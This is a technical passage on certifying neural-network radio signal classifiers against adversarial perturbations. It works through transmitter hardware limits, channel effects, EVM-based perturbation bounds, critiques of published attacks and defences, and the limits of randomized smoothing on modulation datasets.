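where τ is the delay in samples, h_k the strength and phase of the kth echo, φ a common phase and ν the carrier offset in cycles per sample. Let H be the set of all combinations of these values that the attacker might face, and G the receiver's processing between antenna and model. The perturbation set is

Δ = { G(p) : a ∈ A, (h, τ, φ, ν) ∈ H },

with p restricted to the W samples of the window. The victim's own channel and the receiver noise don't appear in H because the clean window already contains them.

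Published threat models simplify this formula. Kim and colleagues leave out echoes and delay. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023) reduce the channel to a single constant gain γ, so that p_n = γa_n. They attack DeepReceiver, a neural network that recovers a message's bits directly from I/Q samples, in *AIR*.

The receiver's processing G is often harmless. A filter that amplifies no frequency cannot increase the perturbation's energy, and scaling by a fixed factor multiplies the signal and perturbation equally. The receiver's converter clips inputs that overload it, but clipping two windows never moves them further apart, so it cannot enlarge the perturbation. Rounding can enlarge it, but by at most one quantization step per coordinate.

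Rescaling each window to norm 1 needs more care, because the attacker's signal changes the scaling factor. Suppose the window before rescaling is y and the attacker adds p with ‖p‖₂ = ρ‖y‖₂, where ρ is less than 1. The sum y + p points at most arcsin ρ away from y, so the perturbation after rescaling satisfies

‖δ‖₂ ≤ 2 sin(½ arcsin ρ).

For a PSR of −10 dB, ρ is 0.316 and the bound is 0.320, so rescaling makes little difference to weak perturbations. The bound applies only to Euclidean scaling. A receiver that scales the magnitudes to sum to 1 needs a different bound.

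### When a certificate covers an attacker

Let C be the certified region around a window x, meaning a set of perturbations for which someone has proven g(x + δ) = g(x). The certificate is valid against the attacker if

Δ ⊆ C.

The proof is that any perturbation the attacker can produce belongs to Δ, and therefore to C, and no perturbation in C changes the decision. For a certified radius R in the Euclidean norm, C is a ball, and the condition is that R exceeds the length of the longest perturbation in Δ.

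This rule determines which simplifications are safe. If an engineer ignores a hardware limit, such as the amplifier's, the set A grows to A′ and Δ grows to Δ′. A certificate that covers Δ′ also covers Δ, so the omission can only make the requirement stricter than necessary. But if the engineer leaves out a channel effect and so considers only some of the channels in H, the calculated set is smaller than the real Δ, and the attacker may produce perturbations that nobody checked.

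The harm from such an omission depends on the shape of the certified region. For a Euclidean ball, the channel's gain directly changes the perturbation's norm, while a phase rotation or carrier offset leaves it unchanged. A delay changes the norm only by determining which part of the waveform falls inside the window. The engineer should take the maximum norm over all window positions, because a waveform whose first 128 samples are weak may have 128 strong ones later.

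The channel can move a perturbation out of other certified regions. Rotation can change the maximum norm, so if a perturbation changes every I and Q value by exactly the certified limit, a 45-degree rotation in the channel makes it exceed that limit by 3 dB. A carrier offset can also shift a perturbation out of a region that contains only certain frequencies.

If Δ does not fit inside C, the attack may still fail, but the certificate gives no guarantee against this attacker.

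### Limits of the transmitter

Mean power is the limit that papers state most often:

(1/N) Σ |a_n|² ≤ P,

where the sum runs over N samples. The choice of N matters a great deal, and a power rating rarely specifies it in terms of the model's windows.

The digital-to-analogue converter, which turns the attacker's numbers into voltages, has a largest output value F, called full scale. It gives a bound in the maximum norm,

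|Re a_n| ≤ F and |Im a_n| ≤ F, or ‖a‖∞ ≤ F,

with F expressed in the units of the transmitted waveform, after amplification. Passing this bound through the channel turns the square into a disc: each received sample has magnitude at most √2 F Σ|h_k|.

A converter with b bits also rounds each coordinate to one of 2^b levels, spaced about q = 2F/2^b apart, so the transmitted value can differ from the intended one by up to q/2. Quantization makes A a finite set, but with 12 bits and 128 samples it has 2^3072 members. An engineer can safely ignore the rounding and allow every value between levels. The spacing also doesn't impose a minimum strength on the attack, because an attenuator after the converter can make the waveform as weak as the attacker likes.

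After the converter comes the power amplifier. Its gain falls as the output approaches saturation, the highest power it can deliver, and this distorts tall peaks. Chen and colleagues therefore limit the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) as well as the mean power:

max |a_n|² / ((1/N) Σ |a_n|²) ≤ β.

They justify the limit on the grounds that the transmitter cannot send high peaks without distortion. But an attacker may accept some distortion, and the distorted waveform still reaches the victim. For a certificate, it is safer to limit the amplifier's output to its saturation power, |a_n|² ≤ P_sat. This limit allows any waveform up to that power, including shapes the attacker did not intend.

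PAPR computed from samples can also be too low. A perturbation whose samples take the values ±1 ± j has constant sample magnitude, so its computed PAPR is 0 dB, the lowest possible. But the amplifier receives a continuous voltage, which can rise higher between samples. An engineer who relies on a peak limit should check it on a finely interpolated waveform.

Bandwidth limits take the form

P_B(a) ≤ m_B for every measurement band B,

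where P_B is the transmitted power in the band and m_B the permitted value. A spectral mask is a list of such values. ETSI's *TS 138 104* (2024), the European edition of the specification for 5G base stations, contains several masks. One of them, for wide-area base stations in many bands above 1 GHz, limits unwanted emissions to −7 dBm per 100 kHz at the edge of the station's channel. (Power in dBm is measured relative to one milliwatt.) The limit falls to −14 dBm at an offset of 5 MHz and stays there up to 10 MHz. Adding up the fifty 100 kHz slots between 5 and 10 MHz gives about 2 mW, so even a compliant station may emit a noticeable amount of power outside its own channel.

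A spectral mask is a legal obligation, and an attacker may ignore it. It belongs in the threat model only if something enforces it, for example a fixed filter in an approved device whose software the attacker has taken over. Certificates that depend on limited bandwidth can more safely rely on the receiver's own filter, because the defender controls it.

Finally, the attacker may transmit for only D consecutive samples, with a_n = 0 elsewhere. Pulsed amplifiers have such a limit for thermal reasons. An attacker may also choose short bursts to avoid notice, as Guesmi and Alouani do in their radar attack, but a defender should not count on that choice. Each of these limits caps the energy that the attacker can put into one window:

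| Limit | Largest transmitted energy in a window of W samples |
|---|---|
| Mean power P, averaged over M windows | M·W·P |
| The same, with a PAPR of at most β over those M windows | W·P times the smaller of M and β |
| Converter full scale F | 2·W·F² |
| Amplifier saturation power P_sat | W·P_sat |
| Mask values m_B, averaged over M windows | M·W times the sum of the m_B |
| Burst of D samples, with D below W | D·P_sat |

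Where several limits apply, the smallest value in the right-hand column is the one to use.

### Why mean power is not enough

An attacker limited to a mean power of P over 100 windows can stay silent for 99 of them and transmit all its energy in the remaining one. That window receives a power of 100P, which is 20 dB above the average. A certificate for perturbations of power P does not cover this perturbation, even though the attacker stayed within its mean-power limit.

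A PAPR limit reduces the gain. At β = 10 (10 dB), no sample's power may exceed ten times the mean, so the average power over any window cannot either, and the attacker gains at most 10 dB. The attacker reaches this bound by transmitting at constant amplitude in only ten of every hundred windows.

The calculation works only if PAPR and mean power use the same averaging period. A constant-amplitude burst has a PAPR of 0 dB when averaged over the burst alone, but its power may be 20 dB above the long-term mean, so the 0 dB figure can understate the demand on the amplifier. A limit on absolute peak power avoids this confusion and is usually more natural for hardware.

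Chen and colleagues average power over one full input of 448 samples, so their power limit ε caps the perturbation's energy at 448ε. The PAPR limit excludes some perturbations but does not lower the maximum Euclidean norm, because a constant-amplitude waveform can use all the allowed energy and satisfy both limits. The PAPR limit therefore does not reduce the radius that a Euclidean certificate must cover in this case.

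Gazit and colleagues repeat a 65,536-sample waveform in a continuous loop. Any 65,536 consecutive samples contain the same energy, so their mean-power limit also holds for each full input to their detector, which spans sixteen loops. The limit would not necessarily hold for each input to a model with 128-sample windows, because the power may vary within the loop.

### Distance and the channel's gain

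Consider a victim's transmitter of 1 W at a distance of 1 km from the receiver, and an attacker of 10 mW at 100 m. With equal antennas and no obstacles, received power falls with the square of distance. The attacker transmits 100 times less power but is ten times closer, which increases its received power by a factor of 100. The two signals arrive equally strong. In decibels,

PSR = 10 log₁₀(P_a/P_s) + 20 log₁₀(d_s/d_a) = −20 + 20 = 0 dB,

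where P_a and P_s are the transmit powers of attacker and signal, and d_a and d_s their distances from the receiver.

At 10 m the same attacker would reach +20 dB, and at 1 m the formula gives +40 dB. A limit on transmit power therefore limits the PSR at the model's input only if the threat model also includes a minimum distance and someone enforces it. If the attacker has a directional antenna, as Guesmi and Alouani assume, its gain over the victim's antenna raises the PSR by the same number of decibels.

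No useful certificate can cover a PSR of 0 dB. A perturbation as strong as the signal x could be −x, which cancels the signal and leaves a window of zeros. To cover it, the certified radius would have to exceed ‖x‖₂, and the model would have to give x the same label as the window of zeros, which it could do for at most one modulation. This argument assumes that the model doesn't rescale its input windows. A real attacker could hardly produce such a perturbation, since cancelling a signal requires knowing it precisely, but a Euclidean ball of that radius still contains it.

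Received power in real channels can be lower or higher than the inverse-square law predicts. Obstacles usually weaken the attacker's signal, but a reflection from the ground can arrive in phase with the direct wave and double its amplitude, which adds 6 dB. Kim and colleagues model the gain as K(d₀/d)^γ ψ h, with a reference distance d₀, a path-loss exponent γ, a random shadowing factor ψ and a fading term h. Because this expression multiplies the amplitude, received power falls as d^(−2γ), and the inverse-square law corresponds to γ = 1. A larger exponent increases the closer transmitter's power advantage. With γ = 2 for both paths, the attacker's signal from 100 m would arrive 20 dB stronger than the victim's signal.

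The fading term follows a Rayleigh distribution, which has no upper limit, so the perturbation set is unbounded and no finite radius covers it. The engineer has to choose a maximum gain and accept a small probability that the channel exceeds it. If all samples of a window share the same fading, the probability that the power gain exceeds t times its mean is e^(−t). Limiting this probability to 1% requires t = 4.6, a margin of 6.6 dB, and limiting it to one in a million requires 11.4 dB. The probability of exceeding the chosen gain is separate from the confidence level of a certificate obtained by sampling, so a complete statement includes both.

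The allowances for peak power and fading add up. In the example, which starts from 0 dB, a PAPR limit of 10 dB permits bursts at +10 dB, and the 1% fading margin raises this to +16.6 dB. Certificates are more plausible against attackers who are far away, have very limited power or need their own message to get through.

### A transmitter that alters its own signal

A radio that disguises its own modulation must keep its signal readable for its partner. Communication standards express this requirement as a limit on error vector magnitude (EVM), which compares the transmitted waveform with an ideal one. 3GPP's *F.2 Basic Error Vector Magnitude measurement*, from the organisation that writes the cellular standards, defines EVM from the difference between the ideal and the measured waveform, relative to the ideal signal's average power. As a fraction,

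EVM = √(error power / reference power), so that PSR = 20 log₁₀(EVM)

if the perturbation is the only error. A limit of 8% then corresponds to a PSR of −21.9 dB.

The limits depend on the modulation, because closely spaced constellation points tolerate less error. iTecSpec's *6.5 Transmitted signal quality*, a reproduction of the 3GPP text, lists these values for LTE base stations:

| Modulation | EVM limit | Corresponding PSR |
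|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 17.5% | −15.1 dB |
| 16QAM | 12.5% | −18.1 dB |
| 64QAM | 8% | −21.9 dB |
| 256QAM | 3.5% | −29.1 dB |
| 1024QAM | 2.5% | −32.0 dB |

For 5G base stations, RF Essentials' *What is the required EVM for each 5G NR modulation order*, a secondary source, gives the same limits from QPSK to 256QAM. It gives 2% for 1024QAM, but that value should be looked up in the current specification before it is used for 5G. The loosest limit is 30%, or −10.5 dB, for a variant of BPSK that 5G handsets use, according to iTecSpec's *6.4 Transmit signal quality*. Conformance tests add a percentage point to most limits to allow for measurement error. For example, iTecSpec lists the LTE test limit for 64QAM as 9%, or −20.9 dB.

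These conversions can underestimate the attacker's perturbation, because EVM measures the distance to an ideal waveform, whereas a certificate is centred on the window that the receiver would have recorded without the attack. A transmitter has errors even when there is no attack. RF Essentials estimates that an amplifier running at the point where its gain has dropped by 1 dB has an EVM of 10 to 12% from this compression alone. If the unaltered and altered waveforms both just meet the 8% limit, with errors in opposite directions, they lie 16% apart, a PSR of −15.9 dB. Without further knowledge of the hardware, an engineer should therefore add 6 dB to the values in the table.

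Limits on average error have the same problem as limits on mean power. The LTE limits apply to measurements over 10 ms. At the usual 30.72 million samples per second, a 20 MHz LTE signal has 307,200 samples in that time, or 2,400 windows of 128 samples. If the amplifier allowed it, an attacker could concentrate all the permitted error in one window and gain 34 dB. The partner would probably lose the affected symbols, but error correction might restore them.

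EVM also omits changes that an ordinary receiver can undo. Before computing the error, cellular tests correct timing and frequency offsets and equalise the waveform, which removes constant phase rotations and slow variations across frequency. These are multiplicative distortions: the transmitter multiplies the signal by a factor c_n, and the perturbation is

δ_n = (c_n − 1) x_n.

Rotating every sample by an angle φ creates a perturbation whose norm is 2 sin(φ/2) times the signal's. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is −15.2 dB at 10 degrees and 0 dB at 60 degrees. The partner's receiver corrects the rotation, so the measured error vector magnitude (EVM) stays the same, but the classifier's input moves far outside any realistic certified radius. To rely on an EVM limit, the defender must either apply the receiver's corrections before the model or train the model to ignore these distortions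 and certify that invariance separately.

The definition also covers only the frequency blocks assigned to the transmission. Error energy outside those blocks is subject to the spectral mask and other emission limits, and a wideband classifier receives it too.

For other transmitters, a different test replaces EVM. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) considers a jammer that sends false echoes to a radar and alters them so that the radar's neural network misidentifies the type of jamming. The altered echoes must still produce convincing false targets after the radar's matched filter compresses each one into a sharp peak. The paper therefore measures how much the highest peak shrinks and how much the background rises. In simulation, the peak lost no power and the background stayed within the radar's tolerance. Such measures could define a perturbation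 set, but converting them into a Euclidean radius would take extra work because the filter suppresses some perturbations that are large at the model's input.

### How published attacks model the hardware

Few published attacks include more than one or two of these limits:

| Study | Power or amplitude limit | PAPR | Converter range | Bandwidth or duration | Channel effects in the attack's design |
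|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mean power per input | Limited by clipping | None | None | Constant gain |
| Xing and colleagues | Maximum norm | None | Given as a reason for the maximum norm | None | Delay, phase rotation, noise |
| Kim and colleagues | Energy of the transmitted waveform | None | None | None | Path loss, shadowing, fading |
| Gazit and colleagues | Mean power at the receiver | None | None stated | None stated | Random time shifts |
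| Guesmi and Alouani | Maximum norm | None | None | Radar's band, short bursts | Random time shifts |
| Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller | Maximum norm | Used to detect attacks | None | None | None |

Chen and colleagues treat PAPR most explicitly. They compute the amplitude √(β × mean power), clip every sample to it and then rescale the waveform to the intended power. A single clip doesn't guarantee the limit, because it also lowers the mean. Take 100 samples, one with power 100 and the rest with power 1, and a limit of 10 dB. The mean is 1.99, so clipping reduces the peak to 19.9. The new mean is 1.19, and the PAPR is still 12.2 dB. Repeated clipping converges to a peak of 11 and a mean of 1.1, which meets the limit. The effect is probably small in the paper's experiments, since three steps of similar size cannot create very high peaks, but anyone basing a threat model on this procedure should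 check the PAPR of the final waveform.

Attacks on DeepReceiver became stronger as the permitted PAPR increased, but they still caused many bit errors when the limit was 0 dB. With a PSR of −10 dB, all three types of attack caused bit error rates above 10% when the energy per bit was at most 4 dB above the noise density. At 8 dB above the noise density, a universal perturbation that did not depend on the received signal still caused an error rate above 5%, compared with about 0.001% without an attack. DeepReceiver is more like 32 two-class classifiers than a modulation classifier, so these percentages don't apply to modulation classifiers, but they do suggest that a PAPR limit alone is weak protection.

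The missing bandwidth limit may matter more. The test signals had eight samples per symbol and occupied about 19% of the sampled frequency range. A perturbation of independent random signs would spread its energy evenly over that range, so about 81% of it would fall outside the signal's band. Signs computed from a network's gradient are not independent, so the real share may differ. A filter in front of the network could remove some of this out-of-band energy, but the paper did not test one.

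Xing and colleagues connect their limit to the converter, but the connection doesn't quite hold. They scale the samples to the range from −1 to 1 and allow changes of up to 0.05 per coordinate. The converter's limit is 1, which is 26 dB higher, so it restricts only the sum of jamming signal and perturbation. They also argue that quantization noise and natural clutter hide a perturbation of this size. Rounding errors reach 0.05 only if the converter has about 20 levels, and even a five-bit converter has 32. On a 12-bit converter, the perturbation would span about a hundred levels. Clutter might still hide it, but that depends on the surroundings. The limit of 0.05 is therefore best read as a choice about stealth, and a defender cannot assume that the hardware enforces it.

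Their treatment of the channel is more useful for a threat model. When designing the attack, they randomly shift each segment of the signal by up to 2% of its length, and then either rotate it by any angle or add noise. Perturbations designed on one network fooled others in 67.0% of cases on average, compared with 56.7% for the best existing method. All the signals were simulated. The jammer sends both the false echo and the perturbation, so the distortions apply to their sum. If a separate attacker sent only the perturbation, the distortions would apply to the perturbation alone.

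A limit in one norm can be checked against a communication standard, as Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's attack illustrates. They changed each coordinate by 0.1, which lowered their classifier's accuracy by 30 to 40% on average. If their samples have a mean power of 1, which the paper does not state, the PSR is −17 dB and the error is about 14% of the signal's amplitude. That would meet the cellular EVM limit for QPSK but exceed the limit for 16QAM.

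## Computing a certified radius with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a certified radius possible by changing the classifier. The receiver makes many copies of the window, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the base model on them and takes the most frequent answer. The certified radius grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. The method uses only the base model's answers, so it works for both small networks like VT-CNN2 and very large ones.

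### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version in general use. Let f be the base model and ε Gaussian noise that changes each of the d coordinates independently, with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f(x + ε) is most likely to take. Call this class A and its probability pA, and let pB be the highest probability of any other class. Then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

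R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.09. With pA = 0.90 and pB = 0.04, the radius is 1.52σ. A certifier who knows only pA has to assume that one other class has all the remaining probability, so pB = 1 − pA. The formula then becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives 1.28σ for pA = 0.90.

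The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB, so the certifier can estimate both by sampling. It holds for any f, so f can include digital processing as well as the network. If f rescales each noisy copy before classifying it, R is still in the units of the window to which the certifier added the noise. The guarantee covers only g, not f alone. An anomaly detector outputs a score instead of a class, so the certifier replaces the vote with a percentile of the noisy copies' scores.

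### Why the worst case is a half-space

The noisy copies of x follow a spherically symmetric distribution in d dimensions, and f labels a fraction pA of them A. A perturbation δ shifts this distribution but does not change the region that f labels A. Since the region's shape is unknown, the proof uses the worst case, which is the shape for which the shift most reduces the fraction labeled A.

At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

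exp(δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Among all regions that hold a share pA of the original cloud, the one that loses most consists of the points with the lowest ratio. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics rests on the same argument.) That region is a half-space, which means everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the shift, the half-space holds the share

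Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

If pA is 0.9, a perturbation of length σ can reduce the share to 0.61, and one of length 1.28σ can reduce it to 0.5. By the same argument, the rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Class A stays ahead if its lowest possible share exceeds the rival's highest, or equivalently if 2‖δ‖₂/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB). Solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the theorem.

A base model could have such a flat boundary, so pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For a linear two-class model, R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Neural networks are usually more stable than the worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier of ImageNet photographs, they found a successful perturbation within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%. The attack failed on the other 47% even at 2R, which allows four times the certified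 energy (6 dB more), although a better attack might have succeeded.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a realistic network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run the base model on n₀ noisy copies of the window and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes k for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p for pA, namely the value at which k or more votes out of n would have probability α.
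4. If p exceeds 1/2, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

This procedure returns an invalid radius with probability at most α. The guarantee requires the fresh copies in step 2. Suppose two classes each have a probability of exactly one half. If the certifier chose the leading class and computed its bound from the same votes, an unusually high vote count for either class would produce a false certificate, which doubles the probability of error. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the procedure usually abstains, because that class rarely gets more than half of the fresh votes.

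Classifying a window without certifying a radius takes fewer noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues compare the votes for the top two classes and abstain if the difference could plausibly arise by chance between equally likely classes. On ImageNet, this procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker may only need to make the receiver abstain, and Cohen and colleagues point out that this is possible inside the certified radius. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can bring the vote close to a tie, and a receiver that uses only 100 copies will then often abstain. The half-space argument also gives a smaller radius, σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(s)), within which A is guaranteed to keep at least a share s of the votes. Requiring s = 0.75 shortens the radius by 0.67σ. A receiver with 100 votes and α = 0.001 would then abstain at most about 3% of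 the time.

### Choosing σ, n and α

The noise level σ sets the trade-off between accuracy and radius. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified only 44% correctly but had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3. The base model has to classify the noisy copies correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with noise of the same σ. This training is essential because a typical noisy copy lies √d × σ from the original, far from anything in a clean training set. The radio dataset RML2016.10a already contains windows at many noise levels, so training on all of it exposes a network to inputs somewhat like the noisy copies.

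The number of votes n limits the radius however stable the model is. The best possible result is a unanimous vote. If the true probability were p, unanimity would occur with probability pⁿ, so the lower confidence bound is the value with pⁿ = α. This gives

R ≤ σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is 0.99931 and the ceiling is 3.20σ. Even a program that always gives the same answer, whose true radius is infinite, can't get a larger one from this procedure. The ceiling rises very slowly with n:

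| Votes n (α = 0.001) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes takes ten times as much computation and raises the largest radius that can be certified by 1.5 dB. Going from there to 1,000,000 votes adds only 1.1 dB.

The ceiling can also be used to check published results. Cohen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 19% on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5. With their standard settings of n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 1.91. Unless they used other settings here, the listed σ must be a misprint.

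Lowering α reduces the maximum certifiable radius only slightly, so there is little reason to accept a weak confidence level in exchange for a larger radius. Half of RML2016.10a contains 110,000 windows, and at α = 0.001 an average of up to 110 of them could receive an invalid radius. Dividing α by 110,000 makes the 99.9% confidence apply to all the certificates together. With 10,000 votes, this lowers the maximum radius from 3.20σ to 2.90σ, or by 0.8 dB.

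### The radius as a perturbation-to-signal ratio

To compare a radius with an attacker's power, the certifier divides its square by the energy of the clean window. The added noise has an average energy of dσ², so its noise-to-signal ratio is dσ²/‖x‖₂². The certified PSR is therefore

R²/‖x‖₂² = (dσ²/‖x‖₂²) × (R/σ)²/d.

The first factor measures how much noise the classifier has to tolerate, and the second is the ratio of certified perturbation energy to noise energy. For a window of 128 samples, d is 256, so at the ceiling of 3.20σ the second factor is 10.2/256, or −14 dB. Even when the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label, the certificate covers only perturbations at least 14 dB weaker than the added noise.

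This loss follows from the half-space argument. The noise spreads its energy over all 256 dimensions, but the proof uses only the component along δ, which has 1/256 of the energy. The attacker can put all its energy into that direction. Most windows will also have a certified radius below the ceiling. If the true pA is 0.9, the radius cannot exceed 1.28σ (with pB = 1 − pA), so the certified perturbation is at least 22 dB below the noise.

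Kim and colleagues used σ = 0.001 on RML2016.10a. At that σ, if the window norm is 0.088, which fits the published measurements but is unconfirmed, the added noise is 14.8 dB weaker than the window and the highest certifiable PSR is −28.8 dB. That limit falls to −49.9 dB if every window has norm 1, as O'Shea and West's description implies.

Most attacks in the literature are stronger than −28.8 dB, the largest perturbation that can be certified. Maroto and colleagues tested their networks at −20 dB, which is about 8 times the largest certifiable energy. Zhang and colleagues' attacks mostly come to around −15 dB (about 24 times), and the drone attack by Gazit and colleagues reached the receiver at −10 dB (about 76 times). Ma and colleagues' attack at −30 dB is not comparable because that ratio refers to spectrogram values.

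Covering the stronger attacks requires more noise. The table gives the minimum for 10,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001:

| PSR to certify | Added noise relative to the window, 128 samples | σ if the window's norm is 0.088 | Added noise relative to the window, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | −16 dB | 0.0009 | −7 dB |
| −20 dB | −6 dB | 0.0028 | +3 dB |
| −15 dB | −1 dB | 0.0049 | +8 dB |
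| −10 dB | +4 dB | 0.0087 | +13 dB |

To certify robustness to −10 dB perturbations on 128-sample windows, the receiver would have to add noise with 2.5 times the energy of the window. Even a signal that arrived without noise would then have an SNR of −4 dB, and the base model would still have to classify practically every noisy copy correctly. For −20 dB perturbations, the noisy copies can have an SNR of up to 6 dB, which is more realistic, though perhaps still too low to distinguish QAM16 from QAM64. Zhang and colleagues object that plain smoothing ignores the structure of modulated signals, and they filter each noisy copy to remove some of the noise before classification.

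### Longer windows

DeepSig's 2018 dataset has windows of 1,024 samples, so d is 2,048. At the same noise-to-signal ratio, the strongest certifiable perturbation is 23 dB below the added noise, compared with 14 dB for 128 samples. The ceiling on R is still 3.20σ, but the norm of a perturbation with fixed power grows with the square root of the window length, so making the window eight times longer lowers the maximum certifiable power by 9 dB.

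But a longer window also contains more evidence, so the classifier may tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues make this argument for photographs, whose content remains visible at a higher σ if the resolution is higher. In the best case for radio, the receiver chooses between two completely known waveforms, and its error rate depends only on the distance between them divided by σ. With eight times as many samples at the same amplitude, the squared distance is eight times as large, so the receiver can add 9 dB more noise without making more errors, which exactly cancels the loss.

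A modulation classifier does not know the transmitted data or the carrier phase, so it cannot add up the evidence in this way. At low SNR it has to rely on statistics such as the average of z² or z⁴. To keep these averages equally reliable as the SNR falls, the number of samples has to grow roughly as SNR⁻² for z² and SNR⁻⁴ for z⁴. Eight times as many samples would then compensate for only about 4.5 dB of extra noise for z² and 2.3 dB for z⁴. This suggests that longer windows usually lower the certifiable PSR, but a certifier should measure the effect on the actual model.

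Splitting the recording can recover part of the loss. Suppose a receiver divides 1,024 samples into eight windows, certifies the same class for each with radius R, and takes a majority vote. An attacker has to change at least four windows to end the majority, which requires a total energy of at least 4R². Over all eight windows, the certified perturbation is 17 dB below the added noise, compared with 23 dB when the model classifies all 1,024 samples at once. However, the base model then has to recognise the modulation from only 128 noisy samples, and the eight certificates have a combined error probability of up to 8α.

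### Kim and colleagues' defence

Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to modulation classifiers in the same paper as their channel-aware attacks. Their defence has training and test-time parts and uses votes only at test time. They added k noisy copies of each window to the training data, then measured the accuracy of VT-CNN2 under attack at an SNR of 10 dB.

Training on ten noisy copies of each window, with σ = 0.001 or 0.005, made the network more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength Kim and colleagues tested. Noise of σ = 0.001 helped more against weak perturbations, and σ = 0.005 helped more against strong ones. At σ = 0.01, the network was more accurate under strong perturbations but less accurate under weak ones. Adding more copies at σ = 0.001 increased robustness further but lengthened training. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy partly to the size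 of the training set. The network has more parameters than there are training windows, so extra data helps even if it is only noisy copies.

If the windows have a norm of 0.088, noise with σ = 0.001 lowers the SNR of a 10 dB window only to 8.7 dB, while σ = 0.005 lowers it to about 0 dB and σ = 0.01 to −5.7 dB. The drop in accuracy at the largest σ is then unsurprising. If the windows had norm 1, σ = 0.01 would leave the SNR at 8.9 dB and the drop would be harder to explain. The drop is therefore another small piece of evidence that the norm is 0.088.

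All these results are accuracies under tested attacks, so they give no certified radius. The description of the defence doesn't state which attack Kim and colleagues used, or whether the attacker recomputed the perturbation for the retrained network. If the attacker reused perturbations made for the original network, part of the gain may come from the mismatch between the two networks.

At test time, they took a network trained with k = 20 and σ = 0.001, made 20 noisy copies of each attacked window and applied Cohen and colleagues' test for the most frequent class. In the first of their two QAM64 examples, the attacker had perturbed the window to look like QAM16. The network labeled 14 copies QAM64 and six QAM16. If both labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.115. This exceeds the 0.05 limit, so the classifier abstained even though the majority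 label was correct.

The paper's formula contains a mistake that could mislead anyone who implements it. It tests the votes against a probability q and defines 1 − q as the confidence level, so q = 0.05 at 95% confidence. The reported p-value of 0.115 comes from testing against 0.5, as Cohen and colleagues do. Testing against 0.05 would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the classifier would not have abstained.

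With more votes, the procedure would probably not have abstained. If the classifier had labeled 70% of 10,000 copies QAM64, the full procedure with α = 0.001 would have returned a radius of about 0.48σ. With only 20 votes, a 15-to-5 split would have passed the test at the 95% level but supported a radius of only 0.11σ.

For the second window, which the attacker had perturbed to look like 8PSK, all 20 copies received the correct label. Kim and colleagues describe the defence as certified with 95% confidence. This confidence applies to the prediction, which means that QAM64 is very probably the smoothed classifier's answer for this window. They report no radius, but the votes would support one. With n = 20 and α = 0.05, the lower bound for pA is 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861, and R is 1.08σ, or 0.00108. For a window norm of 0.088, this corresponds to a PSR of −38.2 dB. (Choosing the class from the same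 20 votes makes practically no difference when they are unanimous.)

The 20 copies surround the attacked window x + δ, while certified accuracy refers to radii around clean windows. A certificate for the attacked window can still be useful, since a receiver in service has no access to the clean one. If ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the radius around x + δ, the clean window lies inside the certified ball and must have the same label. Here, that requires a perturbation weaker than −38.2 dB, but Kim and colleagues do not give the strength of the perturbations in these two examples. A perturbation at −20 dB would have a norm about eight times the radius, so the unanimous vote would not guarantee the same label for the clean window.

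The two examples show how the vote works, but they do not measure certified accuracy. That would require running the full procedure on clean test windows, with thousands of votes per window. The noise already in a received window cannot replace the added noise, because the theorem requires many independent draws around the same window and a recording contains only one draw of receiver noise.

### Certifying with fewer votes

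The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle for radio receivers. At a million samples per second, a 128-sample window lasts 0.128 milliseconds, so certifying every window as it arrives with 10,000 votes would require 78 million runs of the base model per second. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image for 100,000 votes on a 2018 graphics card. VT-CNN2 is much smaller than their ImageNet model, but a receiver would probably still have to certify only selected windows or certify them later.

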